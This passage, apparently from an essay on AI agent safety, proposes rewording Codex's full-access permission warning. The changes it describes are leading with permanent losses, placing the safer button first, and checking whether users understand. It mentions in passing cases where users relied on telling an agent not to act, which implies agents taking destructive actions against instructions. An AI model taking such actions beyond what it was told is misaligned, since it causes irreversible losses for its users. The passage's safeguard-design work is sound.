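> [Use Auto-review] [Give full access for this session]

The new text names permanent losses and offers a practical alternative. The user agrees only for one session, and only to risks they have the right to take. The text also explains what stopping the agent can't undo. The line about instructions addresses the mistake that Lemkin, Yue and Crane all made.

It is also more than twenty times as long, so many people will skip parts of it. That is why the most serious risks come first and the safer choice is the first button. Regular users would soon stop noticing the text if they saw all of it at every start. OpenAI could show it in full the first time and whenever the agent's access changes, and show a one-line reminder at other times. A script can't answer a dialog, so Codex would have to refuse to run a script with full access until the person responsible for it had accepted the warning.

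Careful wording alone cannot ensure that users understand a warning, as Google found when it rewrote its browser warning. To check, OpenAI would need to ask people who had just chosen full access whether Codex could now delete a file outside the project, and what would happen if they told it not to. If many answered wrongly, OpenAI would have to revise the text again or reduce what the flag permits.
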